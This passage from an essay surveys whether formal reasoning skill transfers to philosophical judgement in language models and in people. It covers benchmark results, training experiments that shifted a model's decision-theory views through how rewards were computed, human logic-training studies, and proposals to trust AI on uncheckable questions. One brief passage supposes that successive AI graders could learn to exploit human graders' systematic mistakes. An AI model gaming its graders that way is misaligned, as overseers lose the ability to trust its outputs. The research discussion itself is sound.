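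The comparison only partly tests that guess, because each of the six Claude and Gemini pairs is the same language model with and without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training, so if practice at mathematics had made Claude a better judge of arguments, both versions would have benefited and the losses would still match. The pairs show only that longer deliberation didn't help. Even without extended reasoning, models can deliberate by writing out an analysis before they give their ratings, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

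The Mistral and Qwen pairs are a better test because they compare separately trained models. The average improvement in these pairs was about 0.003, which fits the guess. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 also fit it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no extended reasoning, but its loss (0.103) was lower than that of o1 (0.122), a reasoning model that came out two months later.

Among OpenAI's models, however, the loss fell from 0.146 for GPT-4o to 0.122 for o1 and 0.094 for o3. This could mean that training in reasoning does eventually improve judgement. But these models may also differ in size, training text and how much non-mathematical material they practised on, so we can't say which change helped.

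Scores on LMCA have kept rising since then. This rules out the most pessimistic version of the guess, that nothing developers currently do improves conceptual reasoning. The milder version could still be true, because the gains could come from better general training or from training models to reason about a wider range of subjects. The August 2026 results don't show which explanation is right, because Cooper and colleagues ran every language model at its highest reasoning setting. Repeating the ten comparisons with current models would be cheap and informative.

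Alternatively, the models of 2025 may have had the ability but not used it, since worked examples in the prompt prevented some errors like the one about Aunt Dahlia. If that is the main problem, better prompts might help more than training in logic.

### Training experiments

Rabern and colleagues' small Llama model got no better at judging validity after practising translation and countermodels. If practice doesn't carry over from one part of logic to another, it seems unlikely to carry over to philosophical judgement. But larger language models may generalize better.

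*Where and What to Reward* compares training with a verifier to training with a learned scorer, and shows which works better for open-ended answers. It doesn't show whether training with a verifier improved or worsened the models' judgement.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* is closer to the experiment described above, because it gave a language model a mathematical rule for choosing and then tested the model on LMCA. The rule assigns a change of *x* dollars the utility −e^(−0.01*x*), so each extra dollar is worth less than the last. A coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 under this rule, so the agent should prefer a sure $40. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

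The researchers wrote twelve descriptions of an agent that follows this rule, and trained copies of four language models to behave as if one of these descriptions were in their prompt. On the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, most of the descriptions raised the share of choices that fit the rule from about 10% to 70% or more.

The language models' judgement of arguments hardly changed. Gemma's average error on LMCA was 0.355 before training and 0.341 to 0.357 after it. For the 31-billion-parameter version, it was 0.318 before and 0.310 to 0.324 after. All the results after training were within the margin of error for the original models. Training copies to be risk-neutral or risk-seeking made just as little difference.

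Only one of the trained characters clearly changed the ratings, and it made the errors worse, at 0.378 and 0.347. It was a control that didn't involve gambling, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum who loves fluorite. This illustrates why such experiments need unrelated training for comparison.

The experiment is a limited test of transfer. The researchers wanted to change the models' preferences about risk, and learning one rule for gambles is much less than learning logic or decision theory. But the models learned to apply an exact rule to new cases without becoming noticeably better or worse at rating arguments.

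The training also affected attitudes to decision theory, most of all in Qwen3.5-9B. Its agreement with evidential theory on DTBench's attitude questions fell from 63% to an average of 53%, and its agreement with causal theory rose from 46% to 53%. The paper suggests that a move towards causal theory suits a risk-averse agent. But the risk-seeking copy of the same model moved even further, to 47% agreement with evidential theory and 56% with causal theory, so risk aversion probably doesn't explain the shift.

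### How a game changed Kimi's opinion

The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* changed attitudes much more directly. In one of its games, two vendors at a fair are copies of the same language model, and each chooses whether to hold its price or cut it. If both hold, each gets 1 point. If both cut, each gets 0. If only one cuts, that vendor gets 2 and the other loses 1.

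The researchers sampled 16 answers from Kimi K2.6 at a time and gave each answer its average score against the other 15. Suppose 12 of the answers hold and 4 slash:

- **Holding** earns (11 × 1 + 4 × −1) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.47.
- **Slashing** earns (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.6.
- **The group average** is (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.6) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.75.

The training reinforces answers that score above the group average and weakens those that score below it, so it favours slashing whatever the mixture of answers in the group. It does so even though each answer scores 1 point when all of them hold and 0 when all of them slash. The method treats the other answers as fixed when it evaluates each one, and does not account for all of them coming from one model. It therefore rewards the choice that causal decision theory recommends.

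In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer that causal decision theory is correct after 70 training steps. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. About a third of the answers that had agreed only with evidential theory switched.

This could happen without a philosophical argument in any of the training prompts. The scores came from a simple calculation, but Kimi's opinion on a disputed question still changed. So a language model's attitude may partly reflect how its developers happened to compute a reward, and the model and its users may not be able to tell.

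The new opinion was also inconsistent. Before training, Kimi never answered yes when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Afterwards it answered yes 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning tended to shift towards agreeing with the forum.

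The researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to detect, and they think it very unlikely that developers train on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might have a similar effect, but a weaker and noisier one. Developers could probably also train a different attitude afterwards. No one yet knows how large the effect would be in a language model that people use.

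## Whether formal skill goes with good philosophical judgement in people

Plato thought that arithmetic made even dull students quicker at everything else. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea for more than a century, mostly with problems that have known correct answers. Most of the evidence on whether formal training also improves people's judgement of philosophical arguments is indirect.

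### Logic courses and the four cards

A common test is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, which Abe and colleagues gave to language models. In the classic version, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

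The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, but people choose the equivalent of the 4 much more often than the equivalent of the 7. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, very few people got the task completely right even after Wason warned them about this mistake and gave them examples.

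In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tested students who had received 40 hours of teaching on the logic of "if". The students did not improve significantly on four selection tasks, according to Attridge and Inglis's *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (2013).

Cheng and colleagues also ran a shorter experiment with a seven-page booklet on the same logic. People with no training made at least one mistake, either choosing a wrong card or leaving out a right one, on 75% of the problems. The figure was 65% for people who read the booklet, 62% for people who saw only worked examples, and 39% for people who had both. The rule seems to have helped little unless people were also shown how to apply it. Brief training on how to check whether someone has met an obligation also helped, especially on problems that people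 could interpret as being about obligations.

The test had only four tasks, and people's scores on selection tasks are unstable. When Stephen Newstead and colleagues gave people the same kinds of task twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.38. The test may therefore have missed a modest benefit from the logic course. Some psychologists also doubt that the selection task measures reasoning with "if" at all.

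Other studies support the same conclusion, though. Nisbett reports in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* that a logic course did not improve undergraduates' reasoning about everyday problems involving "if", while less than an hour's training in statistics changed how people explained everyday events, such as why a woman who returns to restaurants where she had an excellent meal is usually disappointed. People with no training in statistics blame the chef or her high expectations, while those with some training notice that an excellent meal is often luck at a merely good restaurant, so the next one will probably be worse.

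Nisbett's explanation is that people already have a rough grasp of chance, which teaching can refine, whereas the less obvious rules for "if" are artificial. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared first-year and third-year graduate students, then retested the first-years two years later. Consistent with Nisbett's explanation, training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about "if", and training in chemistry didn't. None of these subjects teaches much formal logic, but psychologists and doctors often ask whether a cause is necessary or sufficient, and lawyers ask whether someone has met a condition.

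### What a year of mathematics changes

Attridge and Inglis compared 44 English school students in their first year of optional mathematics, at about the age of 16, with 38 who took English literature and no mathematics. Both groups took a 32-item test at the beginning and end of the year. For each item, students read a rule about a card, such as "if there is a T, there is a 7", and a second fact, then judged whether a conclusion followed.

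| Inference from "if T, then 7" | Valid? | Change among mathematics students, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| There is a T, so there is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| There is no T, so there is no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| There is a 7, so there is a T | No | −0.47 |
| There is no 7, so there is no T | Yes | −0.45 |

The mathematics students accepted the two fallacies less often, but they also accepted fewer valid inferences of the last kind. The literature students didn't change significantly on any of the four.

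This pattern fits the material conditional less well than it fits a reading on which "if T, then 7" doesn't apply to cards without a T. Agreement with the material conditional rose by 0.49 standard deviations, and agreement with the other reading rose by 0.88. Philosophers have good reasons to reject the material conditional as an account of the English "if", so moving away from it need not be a mistake. But nearly every theory of "if" makes the last inference valid for a plain rule about cards, so the students did get worse at that inference.

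The course didn't teach the logic of "if" directly, and only one of the 929 questions in three years of its examinations contained an "if … then" sentence. Attridge and Inglis suggest that solving equations is practice in assuming something and working out what follows, which is the first inference in the table. Solving equations gives little practice in reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

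The mathematics students had chosen their subject and began the year with higher scores on tests of intelligence and reflection. The result remained when Attridge and Inglis adjusted for those scores, and changes in the scores during the year didn't explain it. But the course might do less for students who were forced to take it.

Quintana and Schunn (2019) looked at grades instead, in a much larger sample of almost 15,000 undergraduates who began in science and health subjects. After an introductory logic course, students' grades rose relative to other students', by 0.18 standard deviations for those who had started university with low achievement. The gain is small and grades are a broad outcome, but the result is a reason not to conclude from the card tasks that logic courses are useless.

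### Philosophy majors

Philosophy majors in the United States have scored well on admissions tests for decades, but this may be because students who are already good at such tests choose philosophy. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), Prinzing and Vazquez found no strong evidence either way about whether studying philosophy helps.

Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, then analysed surveys of 649,511 students at 804 colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students filled in one survey when they arrived and another when they were about to graduate. The main results come from comparing philosophy majors with other students after adjusting for their scores on arrival:

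| Measure at graduation | Philosophy majors' lead, in standard deviations | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal test for graduate school | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| Law school admission test | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Mathematical test for graduate school | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Self-reported habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-reported openness to other views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

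A student whose verbal score on the SAT, the main US college admission test, was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The adjustment is meant to remove the effect of this self-selection. Family background, schooling and most other early influences have already affected students' scores by the time they reach college, so comparing students with the same starting scores also removes much of the effect of those influences, including unmeasured ones.

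Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the best philosophy students went on to take the later tests. Students with higher SAT scores were more likely to take the test for graduate school, but this tendency was no stronger among philosophy majors. A second method, which weighted students by how likely they were to choose philosophy given their background, gave nearly the same estimates.

The verbal result looks fairly solid to me. The law school result is more vulnerable because, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. Suppose future philosophy majors arrive 0.5 standard deviations ahead on logic and the SAT captures only half of that lead. The other 0.25 would remain after the adjustment and make up most of the 0.35. Giving students the same logic test at the beginning and end of their degree would remove this doubt. But no adjustment for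 starting scores can rule out that philosophy attracts students who were going to improve faster anyway.

Even if the whole effect is real, it suggests that studying philosophy improves performance on tests with an answer key, not that skill on such tests makes someone a better judge of philosophical arguments. Prinzing and Vazquez mention one study with an outcome closer to judging arguments. In 2024 Farieta and Delprato found that Colombian student teachers who had studied philosophy did better than matched students who hadn't on a test of reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

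Courses can also teach informal reasoning directly. In *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, Watson discusses a 2026 field experiment by Bishop, Feltz and Conway in which critical thinking classes reduced some common biases. Watson still doubts that students who do well in such a course go on to think critically in real life.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Another way to study philosophical judgement is to test whether irrelevant factors affect it. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an online experiment in which participants judged pairs of moral cases in varying order. The participants included more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and larger groups of other academics and non-academics.

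One pair came from the trolley problem. In one case, you can save five people from a runaway vehicle by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them only by pushing someone into its path. People who judge the pushing case first tend to judge the switching case more harshly, so they are more likely to treat the two alike.

The order in which philosophers saw the cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. This is worrying because many philosophers defend such principles partly by appealing to their judgements about cases.

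In a second paper, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a problem based on one by Tversky and Kahneman. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Tversky and Kahneman found that 72% of people chose the first programme. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people will die, only 22% chose it.

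Philosophers were as susceptible to this change of wording as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't help. Philosophers who said they were familiar with these problems, had a settled opinion or were experts on the issue did no better.

There are several objections to treating these results as a measure of philosophical expertise:

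- **The task is unlike philosophers' work.** Philosophers spend months on a paper, reread it and answer critics, and a short pause in an online experiment is a poor substitute. But the cases were familiar ones, and people who had already settled their opinion should have had an answer ready.
- **Order effects can come from trying to be consistent.** Someone who has just condemned pushing may notice that switching also kills one person to save five. This is a reasonable thought, but it is equally available to people who see the cases in the other order, so it can't justify different final views.
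- **The range of problems is narrow.** These were short cases, mostly about harming some people to save others. A logician who is unsteady about trolleys may be perfectly steady about validity.
- **Participants were volunteers.** They reported their own degrees and expertise, and those who answer such surveys may not be typical.

The first objection seems the strongest to me. It suggests that philosophers' expertise lies more in arguments than in quick verdicts, which is also why Cooper and colleagues asked experts to rate critiques instead of conclusions. The order in which experts read the critiques might still affect their ratings, and giving different raters the same critiques in different orders would show how much.

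### Reflection and philosophical views

Philosophers do better than most people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes, but many people say 100.

In 2010, Jonathan Livengood and colleagues compared more than 4,000 philosophers and non-philosophers and found that philosophers did better on a test of reflective thinking, even among people with the same level of education. The researchers didn't know whether studying philosophy had made the philosophers more reflective. In a 2024 paper, Prinzing and Vazquez reported that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general average, which suggests that much of the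 difference exists before people study philosophy.

Nick Byrd asked whether more reflective people hold different philosophical views, using two surveys of 1,299 people in total, some of them philosophers. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to be atheists and to accept harming one person to save several. Most links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared once Byrd controlled for factors such as skill with numbers, personality, age, gender and philosophical training, but a few remained, including the one with belief in God.

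Using these correlations to rank the views would be a mistake. The questions on reflection tests are mostly arithmetic, so the scores partly measure skill with numbers. Someone who resists the tempting answer to an arithmetic puzzle may be better at checking sums without being better at weighing arguments about God. A defender of atheism could reply that a habit of questioning what seems obvious ought to help with any subject. That is possible, but a theist could say that reflective people in today's universities are more exposed to arguments for atheism. Comparing scores with opinions at one moment can't test either explanation. That would take a study that followed people for years and recorded which arguments they had met.

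### What specialists believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 philosophers answered questions on a hundred topics. Respondents were fairly evenly divided on Newcomb's problem, but decision theorists strongly favoured taking both boxes. On Sleeping Beauty, about 28% of respondents favoured 1/3 and 19% favoured 1/2, so more than half took neither side.

Most specialists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The simplest explanation is that they know the arguments best, and perhaps the best arguments favour taking both. Most people would explain a majority view among chemists the same way, but in philosophy there are two rival explanations.

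One possibility is selection. In the 2009 round of the survey, more than 70% of philosophers of religion favoured theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Few atheists would accept this as strong evidence for God, because people who already believe are more likely to specialize in the philosophy of religion. Hardly anyone chooses a career because they already favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But people who find causal reasoning natural may enjoy decision theory, where the leading theories are causal, and others may leave the field.

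Specialists' preference for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem may also come from shared training. Students learn decision theory from a small number of teachers and textbooks, and if most of these favour causal decision theory, the students' agreement adds little to the evidence their teachers already provided. Readers of LessWrong, many of whom have also spent a long time on the problem, mostly favour one box. They aren't academic specialists, and they also learned from a few influential writers. Still, if careful thought were enough to settle the problem, we wouldn't expect two groups who have thought about it so much to lean so strongly in opposite directions.

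A survey of students before and after a decision theory course could help to separate these explanations. If selection is responsible, students who later specialize should already favour two boxes before the course. If training is responsible, students' views should move towards their teacher's, so students of one-boxers should move towards one box. If students moved towards two boxes whichever view their teacher held, that would be good evidence of insight.

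Formal skill by itself doesn't produce agreement. Elga and Lewis, both highly skilled formal philosophers, agreed about the calculations in the Sleeping Beauty problem but defended different answers. Their skill was still useful, because each could work out exactly which premises the other had to reject.

### The study that would answer the question

None of these studies measures both formal skill and the quality of informal philosophical judgement in the same philosophers. Even the large data set on philosophy majors can't link test scores to self-reported habits of mind, because the scores come from students who graduated between 1994 and 2004 and the self-reports from those who graduated in 2010 or later.

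The closest evidence is a 1992 study by Michael Morris and Nisbett of graduate students in philosophy. According to Nisbett's review, two years of graduate study did not improve their reasoning with "if", but it did improve their reasoning with some types of syllogism and their ability to come up with damaging objections to a claim. This suggests that a formal skill and an informal one can develop separately. But the study looked at the effects of training, so it doesn't show whether the students who were best at logic also had the best objections.

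A direct study could give the same people two tests. In the first, they would judge validity, build countermodels and apply each decision theory to find which choice it favours. In the second, they would rate critiques of philosophical texts, and researchers would compare their ratings with those of experts who had never met the participants. If the true correlation between the two scores were 0.2, the study would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would also need a test of general verbal ability, because a strong reader would probably do well on both tests.

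To find out whether teaching logic improves judgement, researchers would have to randomly assign students to a logic course or another course. If the benefit were 0.2 standard deviations, they would need almost 400 students in each group. That is a large but not unreasonable number, and a university whose logic course has more applicants than places could assign the places by lottery.

### From people to language models

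Some of these findings probably carry over to language models. Models learn from text that people wrote, and *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that a problem's subject matter affects their reasoning too. In people, training reduces some errors more than others. In the experiments in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, people were asked to judge arguments by logic alone, before and after training in deduction. Training made them much less likely to accept arguments that only resemble valid ones, but over the whole experiment they accepted believable conclusions far more often than unbelievable ones.

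Forty hours of logic may involve a few hundred exercises, while a developer can train a language model on millions. With such different amounts of practice, the size of any effect in people is unlikely to be the same in models. A failure to transfer after 40 hours is therefore weak evidence about the effects of far more practice, and a model could also fail to transfer skills where people succeed.

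People choose what to study, so Prinzing and Vazquez needed many records and careful adjustments to account for self-selection. With language models, researchers can give identical copies different training and compare them directly. They can also show the same model the trolley cases in both orders, in separate conversations, so that the first doesn't affect the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could only compare groups, because nobody can judge the same pair of cases for the first time twice. For both questions, experiments on language models can be better controlled than any study of people.

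## Whether success on checkable questions justifies trust on uncheckable ones

*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), by Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, gives the example of stars that have receded beyond the edge of the observable universe. Astronomers are confident that these stars still exist, although no telescope can show them. The physics that correctly predicts what telescopes do show gives no reason to think that stars vanish at the edge, so astronomers trust it there too.

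Some writers hope to extend this kind of trust to philosophy. Their argument is roughly:

1. Some way of reasoning gives mostly correct answers to questions that people can check.
2. An AI system uses the same way of reasoning on questions that nobody can check.
3. Those questions have correct answers too.
4. A way of reasoning that mostly finds the correct answers to checkable questions also mostly finds them elsewhere.
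5. So the system's answers to uncheckable questions are mostly correct.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, since computers now check very long proofs written by language models. Wei Dai mainly doubts premise 2, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts premise 3 for some of ethics, and other critics attack premise 4. Astronomers have a theory of why the edge makes no difference. The main dispute is whether anyone has a comparable reason to think this about philosophy.

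### Shulman's proposal

Bentham's Bulldog reports a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that would put the argument into practice:

1. Train several AI systems, each far more capable than any person, to follow different "epistemic constitutions", which are sets of norms for reasoning. One system might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity.
2. Test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
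3. Keep the ones that do best.
4. Ask them the questions that nobody can check.

Shulman described an earlier version in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. His rules included asking whether you would judge the evidence the same way if it helped the other political side, and writing down a hypothesis before collecting data. Shulman said that perhaps half of the studies in leading journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. But when journals accept studies based on their plans, before there are any results, the findings hold up about as often as they should. So people can measure whether a rule of reasoning helps.

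Shulman's conclusion was more modest than line 5. He thought that extending well-tested rules to hard questions would probably work much better than people's current methods. That requires only a weaker form of premise 4, that a reasoner who does better than people on checkable questions tends to do better on others too. Bentham's Bulldog is similarly cautious, and gives odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

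Shulman suggested testing the rules on hard questions by giving a system only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether it could forecast quantum mechanics. But there are few independent tests of this kind, because there is only one history, and correcting a system's answer about quantum mechanics also gives it a hint about nuclear weapons. With so few tests, a bad constitution could pass by luck. If 1,000 constitutions did no better than guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions, we would expect about six of them to get at least 16 right. This is one reason to want, as Shulman did, a set of rules too small and simple for anyone to tailor to the test.

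Systems that pass the tests by luck are a smaller problem than systems that pass equally well but disagree about philosophy. Suppose two systems are identical except that one follows causal decision theory and the other follows evidential decision theory. They would do equally well at proving theorems and forecasting elections, but give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem. Two systems that differed only in whether they answered one third or one half to the Sleeping Beauty problem would tie in the same way. The tests can filter out only the habits of reasoning that affect checkable answers. That would still be useful, because some of those habits, such as demanding less evidence for conclusions one likes, probably lead to mistakes in philosophy too.

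If the surviving systems agreed, that would be some evidence that they were right. Shulman compares this with scientists of every religion agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived. But those scientists could all examine the rocks, while AI systems that learned from much the same text might share a mistake.

### When success in science rewards the wrong traits

Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that reasoning well about checkable questions may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to start with.

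Simplicity helps scientists make better predictions. Suppose a scientist takes ten slightly inaccurate measurements of something that grows steadily. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it fits the errors as well as the growth, so it will probably predict the eleventh measurement less well than a straight line would. An AI system that learned from such cases to prefer simple theories might then favour utilitarianism, which has one principle, over a theory with separate duties to keep promises, repair harm and help others, even though no experiment has shown that morality is simple.

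A defender of the plan can reply that moral judgements contain errors too, as the effects of question order on philosophers' judgements suggest, so a theory that fits every judgement also fits the mistakes. This supports some preference for simpler theories, but it doesn't show how strong that preference should be. Scientists can find out by testing predictions against new measurements, but in ethics the new data are more judgements, often from people with the same biases.

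Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent systems might have better intuitions than people, who often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. For example, someone might pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Most people would call that a bias, but a few philosophers deny that numbers matter in the way that judgement assumes, so even correcting it means taking a position on a disputed philosophical question.

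The essay also replies that if this plan fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of the right answers. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the plan works. The research organization Forethought published the essay, and one commenter pointed out that we don't have to rely on extrapolation alone. If ethics differs from science in a relevant way, we can try to adjust for the difference, and we can ask whether a system's norms seem plausible in themselves. Another commenter suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. Both ideas are sensible, but people are confident about different things. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, claims to know that 1/3 is the right answer in Sleeping Beauty.

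Carlsmith raises a more basic objection in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case. People may still care that an AI system extends them in a recognizably human way. Teaching a system to do this may be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture. If so, success in physics is a poor guide to how a system will extend moral concepts, because it could be just as good at physics and extend them in alien ways.

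Bentham's Bulldog answers that many philosophical questions, such as whether God exists, don't depend on human attitudes, and that if moral truth is whatever people would value after ideal reflection, an AI system could try to work out what that is. This is a good answer about God but a weaker one about ethics, because the values people reach might depend on the order in which they meet the arguments, and then there would be no single result to find.

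### Dai and Williamson on the method of philosophy

Dai's objection to premise 2 is that nobody can state how philosophical reasoning works, so nobody can tell whether a system reasons the same way in philosophy as it does elsewhere. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), an online forum post, quotes Dai's remark that people seem to understand the method of science much better than the method of philosophy.

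Mathematicians use logic and set theory to define exactly what counts as a proof. The nearest equivalent for science is Solomonoff induction, a rule the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting data. The rule considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the data are 0101010101, the short program "keep printing 01" has much more weight than a program that prints those ten digits and then something else, so the next digit is probably 0. No computer can apply the rule exactly, because it would have to know which programs eventually produce an output. Dai accepts that both accounts are far from perfect, but sees nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

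Philosophers seem unsure what their method is. *Can Philosophy be a Rigorous Science?* (2009) remarks that it is hard to imagine a royal institute of physics holding annual lectures on "conceptions of physics".

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) compares philosophy to an endless debate. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of objections and replies after which everyone can stop. The paper also compares philosophy to a program that may go on revising its output forever. Even if the program is already showing the right answer, an observer can't tell whether it will change again.

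Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as the debate goes on. He thinks an AI system might learn to evaluate arguments from examples. The other two parts look much harder, because there are few examples of new arguments to learn from, and changes in how a philosopher thinks are mostly hidden. LMCA, the critique-rating test, covers only evaluation.

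This case is weakened by the fact that people often do things well without an explicit account of how. Newton did physics long before Solomonoff formalized induction, and children learn to speak without studying grammar. Logic and set theory give mathematicians a standard that anyone can use to check a proof, but not a method for finding one. So Dai's argument doesn't show that AI systems can't do philosophy, but it is stronger as an argument about trust, because a system might reason well without anyone being able to confirm it.

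Timothy Williamson's lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?*, given for the centenary of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, argues that philosophy is a science in the broad sense of a systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. This sense includes mathematics and history, while the narrow sense covers only natural science, with its experiments and measuring instruments. Williamson counts logical proofs, everyday knowledge and judgements about hypothetical cases as philosophical evidence, and points out that physicists use thought experiments too. He describes the belief that philosophy is unlike every other subject as a somewhat narcissistic delusion.

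The 2026 forum post applies Williamson's general view to AI, though his lecture isn't about AI. On this view, if AI systems can automate the natural sciences and mathematics, they should be able to automate philosophy too, because the methods overlap. And if philosophy advances through many small contributions, thousands of copies of a system could work on it at once. The post nevertheless treats Dai's view as more likely to be right.

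Even if Williamson is right, premise 4 doesn't follow, because the sciences, in the broad sense, differ greatly in how checkable their results are. A program can check a proof about prime numbers but not an explanation of why a general lost a battle. Philosophy could be as respectable as history and still lack the checks that have helped AI systems so much in mathematics.

Williamson also says that scientists need two kinds of knowledge about a formal model. Astronomers who treat planets as points need to know how the points move, which is mathematics, and in which respects real planets behave like points, which they can test by measuring where the planets are. When a philosopher represents a person's beliefs as exact probabilities, there is often nothing to measure that would test whether the beliefs behave that way.

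### Philosophy as the questions that remain

On another view, philosophy is whatever people study before they have a reliable method. Physics was once called natural philosophy, and psychology separated from philosophy as it adopted experiments. After Williamson's lecture, an audience member called it "oddly tragic" that philosophy kept giving its methods away to other fields, such as computer science and statistics.

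If this view is right, checkable questions are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose philosophers apply a method to 100 questions. It works on 60, which become checkable and move to new fields, and fails on the other 40, which stay in philosophy. The method will have worked on every checkable question, although it has failed on every question that remains. This is an extreme case, but any tendency in this direction weakens premise 4.

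The excerpts from *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge* list many claims as established that either have the form "if this theory is true, then so is that one" or describe a theory's strengths and difficulties. For example, the view that only the present exists fits our experience of time but has trouble explaining what makes statements about the past true. Such results don't tell us whether a theory is correct.

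There are two reasons not to take the argument too far. First, the border between philosophy and other fields is not clean. Linguists adopted the philosophers' analysis of necessity in terms of possible worlds, and both groups still use it. Second, every question that has left philosophy was once one of its open questions. People made progress on computation before it had an exact definition, so careful thought without a settled method sometimes works. But we can't count how often, because we don't know who is right about the questions that are still open.

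Someone working on a checkable question can also get feedback along the way. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. A reasoner who gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. A language model writing code can run it, see an error and try again, so its final success depends on the checker as well as on its own reasoning. In philosophy the model has no such checker, and the same reasoning may do much worse.

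### Whether judging an argument is easier than finding one

Perhaps people don't need to trust a system's record if they can judge its arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that recognizing good philosophy is easier than doing it. Many people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good without being able to write as he did. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. This would produce systems somewhat better than the philosophers, which would then grade the next generation, and so on.

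Mathematical proofs are much easier to check than to find, but the best moves in chess are not. To confirm that a move is best, you may have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so anyone who could quickly check whether a move is best could also find the best move by checking all 30. As the board gets larger, the time needed for either task grows exponentially in the worst case.

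Judging a philosophical argument may be more like chess. An argument is good if every objection has a reply that survives every further objection. With ten serious responses at each of six stages, there are a million lines of debate to follow. But nobody can list every possible argument the way a chess player can list every legal move, so coming up with a new argument can be much harder than judging it.

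Philosophers had missed Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge, but could understand and accept them quickly. One good case is enough to refute a definition, but showing that a definition is right would mean ruling out every counterexample, including those nobody has thought of. Medvedev logic has the same asymmetry, because we can refute formulas with countermodels but have no complete system of proofs. So an AI system's objections to a theory may be much easier to check than its claim that a theory is correct.

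Critics have other doubts about the ladder. A reader of the essay said it was not at all obvious that recognizing good philosophy is easier than doing it, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted in an interview for Forethought that systems could grade one another well enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI systems to do safety research, describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If philosophy is such a task, adding graders doesn't help, because they make the same mistakes, and each new generation of systems could learn to exploit those mistakes.

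Grandmasters often can't follow why a chess program prefers a move, but they trust it because it wins. Philosophical debates have no clear wins that could justify trust in the same way.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), Carlsmith suggests a more cautious use of checkable success in research on making AI safe. He proposes first automating the work that experiments and formal methods can check, then using the results to help with the conceptual work. A philosopher could similarly let a system prove what follows from each theory, then weigh the theories without its help. That use doesn't depend on premise 4.

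### What formal philosophy could test

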